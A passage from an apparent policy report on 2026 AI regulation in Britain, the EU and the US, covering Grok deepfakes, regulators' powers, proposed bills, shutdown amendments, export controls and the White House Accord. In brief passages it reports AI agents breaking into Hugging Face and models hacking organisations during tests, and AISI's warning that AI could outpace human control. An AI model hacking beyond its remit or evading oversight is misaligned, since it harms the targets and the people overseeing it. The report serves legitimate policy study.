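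Companies that receive such demands have limited grounds to refuse. On 30 October 2026 the High Court dismissed challenges by X, Meta and TikTok to other information notices from Ofcom. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and a court reviews only whether that decision was rational. The court judges for itself whether a notice is proportionate, but a company that complains of the burden must prove it with evidence. Ofcom can also send a notice to anyone it believes holds the information, which could include the builder of a chatbot that a platform uses.

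### The European Commission's investigation

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The term covers broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or gender-based violence, not only the dangers of powerful AI models. The Commission first ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It then opened a formal case. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that X may have had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's features.

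X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a difficult area but classed its spread as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, it could establish that a platform cannot leave an AI feature out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product.

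The case may take a long time. Since 2023 the Commission has announced 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the DSA and fined three companies, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports. One was X, fined €120 million in late 2025 after a two-year investigation, partly because its blue checkmarks deceived users. X is challenging the fine in court. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach", Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

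### What the four responses achieved

It is hard to tell which authority changed X's behaviour. By the time X announced its new measures in mid-January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation, the Commission had told X to keep its documents, and the company was facing widespread bad publicity. After the blocks, X made specific promises to the governments that had imposed them. Ofcom's slower investigation found a failure in age checks that nobody had raised in public. According to the latest reports, neither Britain nor the EU had issued a fine over Grok.

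Reuters found that the measures did not always stop Grok from producing sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. Malaysia and Indonesia had relied on what X told them when they restored access, which is a weak basis if the safeguards can fail in this way.

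British regulators divided the work. The ICO opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February, and Ofcom said the two bodies were in close contact. The ICO is examining the development of Grok, including whether xAI built in safeguards against harmful images, whereas Ofcom's case concerns X as a platform. The cases fall under different laws, and a company could break one law without breaking the other.

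### The gap in British law

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could investigate an image that Grok posted on X, but not the same image if a user made it in the standalone Grok service and kept it there. The Act does not regulate a chatbot if its users do not interact with one another, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Much of what a regulated chatbot produces also falls outside the Act. Ofcom could ask whether standalone Grok kept children away from pornography, but it could not investigate whether the service was creating illegal images.

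xAI restricted the standalone service anyway. After contact with Ofcom, it blocked users from making images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Ofcom reported in October that the company had since stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images through the service, and had stopped its "companion" chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom thus obtained changes that it may not have had the power to order. But xAI had reasons to cooperate that another developer might lack, since Ofcom was already investigating its sister company and considering a case against xAI over age checks.

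Parliament has since given ministers a way to close the gap. In May 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told the House of Commons that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief. Those chatbots remain outside the requirements until ministers use this power. Even then, rules on illegal content would not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

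### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU went further and banned the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited the sale, supply or use in the EU of AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual or intimate images, or child sexual abuse material. The ban came in the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Victims and organisations can complain to these authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

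Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. She argues that the DSA already required X to deal with the risk, and that the Commission should show it can enforce that law before legislators add to it. Her argument is convincing for X but less so for a small website that only undresses people in photographs, because the DSA's risk-assessment duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. The new ban applies to providers of any size, and it applies before anyone has shared an image.

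The ban still has to be enforced, and one day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had known the date for months. On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which lead people to these tools, what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps.

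A general image generator is a harder case than a dedicated app, because it has many lawful uses and may produce a banned image only when a user bypasses its safeguards. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Banks and frontier AI

The UK's point-of-use policy relies on sector regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. In September 2026 the FCA published a review of how these firms use and prepare for frontier AI models that can find flaws in software. Firms can use these models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, but criminals can also use them to break in.

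The FCA found that the models discover flaws faster than many firms can repair them, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. Some firms received long lists of plausible findings and did not know which to deal with first. Firms usually rate each flaw by severity and start with the worst. But AI models can combine several minor flaws into one route of attack, so a bank that repairs only the serious ones may leave the route open. The FCA concluded that a firm's governance, controls and human oversight mattered more than which model it used.

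A financial regulator is well placed to give this advice. It can ask a bank who is responsible for repairs, how quickly they happen and who checks the model's findings. It cannot ask the same of an AI developer that sells no financial services, or tell that developer to delay a model until banks have repaired their systems. Banks can prepare for such a model, but only the developer decides when to release it. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities.

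### How far existing law reaches

In the same Commons session in May, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of these cases were already illegal under existing law. He was right, and this helped regulators act within days of the first reports, although the law had not prevented the images either.

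The Grok case suited existing law unusually well. The images were public, child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and X is a well-known company with users and revenue to lose. Regulators have a harder task when they cannot identify a website's owner, or when people download a model and run it on their own computers, which leaves no service to fine or block.

Both the Online Safety Act and the DSA required X to assess risks before it made major changes to its service, so the common criticism that existing law applies only after the damage is not quite true here. The weakness was that X carried out the assessment itself and did not need anyone's approval to proceed. A new AI statute that relied on developers to assess their own models would have the same weakness, unless a regulator also checked the assessments in time.

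Existing law is weakest against the company that builds a model. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, while the service was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A regulator with powers over developers could have asked about staffing before the images appeared. Data-protection law lets the ICO ask some questions of this kind, but only because Grok processed photographs of real people. It would help little with a model that could assist in making a biological weapon, and criminal law would punish the attacker only after an attempt.

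Courts might use existing law to set conditions on the development of future AI models, even in cases about harm from current products. Florida's Attorney General is suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children from ChatGPT and has asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without independent oversight. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

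## Why has the United Kingdom not given a regulator powers over AI developers?

No regulator in the United Kingdom can require an AI developer to hand over a model for safety tests or to hold back a release that looks dangerous. Two governments in a row have accepted that the most powerful models may need binding rules, and the Labour Party promised such rules before it won the 2024 general election. By early December 2026, ministers had not introduced a bill. The main arguments for waiting are that existing regulators can control AI where people use it, that new rules might put off investors, and that Britain gains from staying close to the United States.

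### Five principles and a deferred duty

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its policy in March 2023, in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own sectors:

1. Safety, security and robustness.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability.
3. Fairness.
4. Accountability and governance.
5. Contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

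The government chose not to put the principles into law. It argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation, and that it could revise guidance faster than an Act. It expected to legislate later to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles, but said it would drop the idea if regulators managed well without it.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government kept this approach, offered regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. But it conceded that the most capable general-purpose models might need binding requirements, and that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks better. It would legislate only if it judged that voluntary measures and existing powers had fallen short. It left office five months later without creating the duty.

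### How a duty to have regard works

A duty to have regard requires a public body to consider something when it makes a decision, but leaves the decision to that body. The best-known British example is the equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. If someone challenges a decision under that duty, the court asks whether the body considered equality seriously and with an open mind. If it did not, the court can quash the decision. The body must then reconsider, but it may lawfully reach the same result.

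If a financial regulator wrote rules on AI lending without considering how a rejected customer could challenge the software's decision, a court could send the rules back under the proposed duty to have regard to the AI principles. Because the principles are non-statutory, the regulator can ignore the question. Since 2017, many British regulators have had a statutory duty to have regard to economic growth, but they have no such duty for the AI principles.

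The duty would still have bound only the regulators. Marlow, the imaginary developer that refused a government test, could have refused just as easily, because a regulator's duty to consider safety gives it no right to see the model. Marlow's legal position would change only if a regulator gained a new power to demand the model, which would make refusal a breach of the law.

### The promise of binding rules

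Labour's 2024 manifesto went further than the white paper. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech of July 2024, but named no bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent body.

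Kyle's emphasis had shifted by February 2025, when he gave a speech in Munich renaming AISI, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". In the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he presented AI as a way out of a decade of slow growth and described the institute's work as rooted in partnerships with the leading developers. That month Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and the *Guardian* reported that ministers had held back the AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration.

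Ministers then decided to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. They were still preparing to consult on the bill in August 2025, when the Ada Lovelace Institute published five tests for the law. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) lists three of them: who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe enough to deploy, and what powers regulators could use to intervene.

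In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not say yes or no, but replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In December a Labour contributor to LabourList blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of an AI bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the new session, did not include one.

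### From the summer's incidents to the AISI letter

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in the cabinet. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. According to CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*, Narayan said in August that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, but he did not say how the government would judge when that had happened.

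A month later, Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. This arguably showed that voluntary access was insufficient, but ministers responded with diplomacy in Washington. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would look at stronger legal protections and at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply only to operators of essential services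 that suffer an attack.

Burnham made a much starker statement on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the Commons select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He drew on a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

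AISI had some measurements to support its concern about speed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Those figures cover only hacking tasks. How soon AI could run its own development is a separate and more speculative question, which may be why the directors stressed their uncertainty.

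Burnham's response was mostly international and financial. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists no new power over them, although one of Burnham's four proposed "guardrails" would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. Under current British law, experts can do that only with the developer's consent.

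### What the critics want

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated AI regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, proposed a wider scheme with a single regulator and an AI Bill covering every sector. The bill would place heavier obligations on riskier systems and ban some uses of AI, and the government would settle the details after a public consultation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists candidates for a ban, including subliminal techniques, the inference of people's emotions, the inappropriate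 use of biometric data, and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

This proposal resembles the EU's AI Act more than Labour's manifesto promise. Much of the committee's concern is about discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions, rather than risks specific to frontier models. Its central complaint applies to both kinds of risk, though. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that British law mostly places responsibility on those who use an AI system, even when the designers caused the problem.

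The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has the most detailed plan for regulating frontier developers. It wants a regulator that can require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

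If AISI stayed separate from the new regulator, its testers would not also fine developers, which could help keep companies open with them. But the regulator would need its own experts to judge AISI's evidence.

Academic work supports parts of this case. Rost gives AISI a low rating because of the same lack of power that the committees describe. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish statutory status from enforcement, which is a reason not to expect too much from a statute alone.

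### Can existing regulators reach developers?

The government's best evidence for relying on existing regulators comes from the ICO, the data-protection regulator. In October 2026 the ICO reported that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had changed their data practices or promised to do so after it examined them. The changes include clearer information for the public and better ways for people to exercise their rights, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). The ICO obtained these commitments from most of the major companies under a law that predates their models. It also told the Joint Committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy and data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation".

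The summer's break-ins, however, happened while the companies were testing models, before any bank, hospital or customer was involved, so there was no point of use at which a sector regulator could have stepped in. The ICO said it was monitoring the incidents, as ITPro's *Reports* notes, but its powers in this area cover only personal data.

Baroness Lloyd said that *most* AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves room for exceptions. That policy suits a spam filter or a tool that reads X-rays. It may not suit the models made by the handful of companies that the manifesto promise concerned, and the point-of-use argument is not a reason to abandon that promise.

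Some defenders of the present system argue that AISI already covers the gap. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, responds that AISI's job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government, and that it therefore depends on developers' cooperation.

### Would a statute cost growth?

Britain leads Europe in AI funding and start-ups. Ministers want to keep that lead, and they believe light regulation attracts investment. Britain's lead is consistent with that belief but does not prove it, because the country also has strong universities, a large financial sector and Google DeepMind's headquarters, and would probably attract AI companies under several kinds of law.

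The cost would also depend on which law Parliament passed. The Joint Committee's bill would cover every sector and could burden small firms, which is why the committee asks for lighter duties on low-risk systems. A law covering only the few companies that build the most powerful models would impose no direct costs on a typical British start-up. It might still hurt the economy if a developer delayed releasing its models in Britain to avoid the tests, because British businesses would then get the best tools later than their competitors abroad.

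The Business Committee argues that safeguards would help growth. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it expects small firms in particular to adopt AI more readily if they trust it. Kyle made a similar point in Munich, saying that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. But the £400 billion estimate does not measure how much of the gain depends on a new regulator, and neither side has shown how much a regulator would help or harm growth.

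### Has staying close to Washington worked?

Britain's light regulation of AI has kept it closer to American policy than to the EU's. If this was meant to secure access to American models, it had mixed results in 2026.

In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to a University of Surrey release. Researchers there recommend that governments negotiate with one another for guaranteed access instead of relying on commercial contracts. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a similar warning given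 to MPs in July, a day before the Commons science committee reported that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, despite the UK's alignment with Washington. But Narayan persuaded Washington to reverse the policy within weeks, and NDTV Profit reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. A government in open dispute with the White House over AI rules might have waited longer for a reversal.

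That possibility is the better argument for caution. The US Justice Department has gone to court to support X's challenge to a European fine, so a British regulator that penalised an American developer could expect a similar reaction, though nobody can tell how severe it would be. But even if Britain avoided every rule the US government might dislike, it would still depend on that government's decisions, as the events of June and September showed.

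### The bills and amendments

Several members of Parliament have made their own proposals without waiting for the government. Most would bind AI developers, but they differ in the powers they would give the state. The table also includes two government bills that ministers often mention alongside AI.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main new powers | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | Lord Holmes | An AI Authority to coordinate regulators, with audits and records of training data | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI |
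| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel MP | A criminal ban, with controls on research and computing power that could lead to superintelligence | Developers, deployers and suppliers of computing power |
| Regulating for Growth Bill (sandboxes) | Government | Temporary relief from existing rules during supervised trials | No new duty on AI developers in general |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government | Reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and tougher fines | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers |
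| Shutdown amendments to the cyber bill | Sobel and Lord Clement-Jones | Emergency orders to switch off AI systems or data centres | Mainly data-centre operators |
| AISI amendments to the cyber bill | Lord Tarassenko | Statutory powers for AISI | AI developers, so far as AISI could compel them |

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, first introduced his AI bill in 2023. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. The bill is close to a framework law, which leaves much of the detail to ministers. They would have to make regulations requiring companies to allow audits by accredited outsiders, and anyone who trains AI would have to tell a new AI Authority what third-party data they had used. The Authority could look for gaps between regulators, but it could not stop the release of a dangerous model. Private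 members' bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, so the 2025 version could not continue after the King's Speech of May 2026 unless it was introduced again.

Sobel's bill is far more severe. He introduced it on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, soon asked Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, so the committee's report and his bill are not fully independent signs of support for a ban, although the committee has members from several parties.

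The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer could hardly test for that safely once the system existed. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the version Sobel introduced, therefore also controls the steps that might lead there:

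- Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain skills in their models, such as hacking, manipulating people or acquiring money independently. Filtering the training data is one example.
- It would be a crime to pursue automated AI research in which the system shapes the goals or methods and no person approves them before each important stage.

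An individual who broke the central ban could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same maximum penalties would apply to automated research, so a team in London whose AI agents chose their own experiments could commit a very serious offence even if the resulting model was harmless. Supporters see this as the purpose of the bill, because AISI's letter identifies the same kind of research as the route to losing control. But the bill would also criminalise work that companies increasingly regard as normal, and they could move it abroad.

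The bill was listed for second reading in the Commons on Friday 13 November. MPs often run out of time on such Fridays before they reach the bills lower on the list, and a single objection can then block a bill they haven't debated. Even a bill that is debated is unlikely to become law without the government's help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes private members' bills mainly as a way to draw attention to an issue and pressure ministers.

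Sandboxes, by contrast, relax the law. The ICO, for example, wants a statutory sandbox that would temporarily loosen parts of data-protection law for innovators. A regulator may learn a good deal from watching the trials, but participation is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out.

### Amendments to the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had reached the House of Lords by October 2026. As the government wrote it, the bill would make hospitals, energy suppliers and similar organisations defend themselves better against cyber attacks, including those that use AI. It would place no duties on AI developers, except those that also run a data centre or provide IT services that the bill covers. Ministers have proposed 64 amendments, including a scheme for high-risk vendors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. They are evidently willing to take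 new powers over technology suppliers when they see a security reason.

Sobel first tried to add AI powers to the bill in May, with the support of 11 MPs. His amendment would let a minister order a data centre or an AI system to shut down if it threatened lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises, and they could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords and said it would be a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

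The government rejected the idea of giving ministers the power to switch off AI models. One objection is that a British minister cannot switch off a model that runs in Virginia, so the power would work well only with international agreement. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says it would cover cases such as criminals using a British data centre for an attack. The power would help in those cases, but it would work less well on the most capable models, which come from American companies with data centres in many countries.

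Lord Tarassenko's three amendments come closest to the powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants, because they would give AISI a statutory role instead of a purely voluntary one. Lord Birt has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend that the law cover more than the current 12 infrastructure sectors. The office would supervise organisations that need protection from attacks. Ministers have rejected the idea of a single regulator.

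Any British law would also have to deal with companies based abroad. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that in March 2026 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, opposed a proposed offence of supplying unsafe chatbots, partly because it would apply only to companies in the UK. Parliament could avoid that limit by regulating anyone who offers a model to British users, as the Online Safety Act does for online platforms.

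Neither government bill would create a regulator for AI developers. The Business Committee has asked ministers to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to begin before 2027.

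## How does the United States oversee frontier AI without a comprehensive federal law?

The United States, home to the developers that Britain most wants to test, also has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. The federal government relies on executive orders, voluntary agreements and statutes passed for other purposes. Some states have gone further and placed binding duties on developers. Congress is now debating whether a federal law should add to those duties or replace them.

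### The orders of 2023 and 2026

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only under a power that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. This duty was binding, but the department could only review the results and gained no new power to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

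Nothing replaced the reporting duty for more than 16 months. Trump then signed a new order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the text in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the process for new models has four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
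3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Developers can decline to take part and face no penalty under the order. Trump also ruled out reading these provisions as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The designation depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

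Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. According to PPC Land, Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. PPC Land also describes the logic of the final order as "structurally identical" to Biden's. Both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public could use them, but Trump invited companies to cooperate, whereas Biden had required them to report.

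Outsiders know little about how the 2026 process works, because the administration kept the framework it agreed with developers confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, as it does for AISI's methods, but it is harder to justify for the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who can see the results.

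### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that each company promised to put in place:

- Monitoring of its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber security and biology, with controls to stop them from hacking into systems.
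- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring and controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor is the most useful part of the Accord. The 2023 commitments included red-teaming by outsiders, but this auditor would examine a company's controls as well as its models. The weakness is that each company picks its own auditor, the Accord sets no common testing method, and the auditor's reports go to the company's board. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a months-long inspection or a week-long reading of its policies.

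Nobody can enforce the Accord, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

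The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported that month. Neither the change in terminology nor the Force gives the government new power over developers. The Force could still matter if it coordinates the departments that do have powers, one of which had already shown how extensive its powers were.

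### The export restrictions on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump had ruled out licensing in his order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This did not legally contradict the order, because the exclusion applied only to the order's own provisions on frontier models and another clause preserved each department's existing authority.

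Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for these controls. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on export regulations that let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

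The letter stretched both powers. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led the industry to conclude that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

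Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company objected that the government's decision lacked transparency and clear technical evidence. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day. DW reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security problems.

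During the 18 days the restrictions lasted, the US government, which had no AI statute, got commitments from one of the world's leading developers. On 26 June another developer, which had shown its new models to the government in advance, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did this at the government's request and called the limited release a "short-term step". The company had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its customers for two weeks.

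An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it went beyond the department's statutory authority. Now that the department has withdrawn the controls, a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. The department could then send a similar letter to another developer without a court having decided whether the first was lawful.

### The FTC inquiry

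The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and go to court if a company refuses. This gives it more power over a reluctant developer than the government's model-testing centre, which depends on voluntary agreements. But the FTC's main power in this area is to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It would have a good case against a company that falsely told customers an outside auditor had checked its safety controls. If a company admitted that its model was dangerous but released it anyway, the FTC would have to argue that the release itself was unfair, which would be much harder.

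The Accord could make the FTC's work easier because six companies have now publicly committed to specific controls. The president called this promise morally binding, but it could also become legally important through consumer law. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it normally obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

### The state laws

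States can pass statutes about AI itself, so they don't need to extend export or consumer law to cover it. California and New York have placed similar duties on frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, with the main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
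| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the state, report serious incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General |
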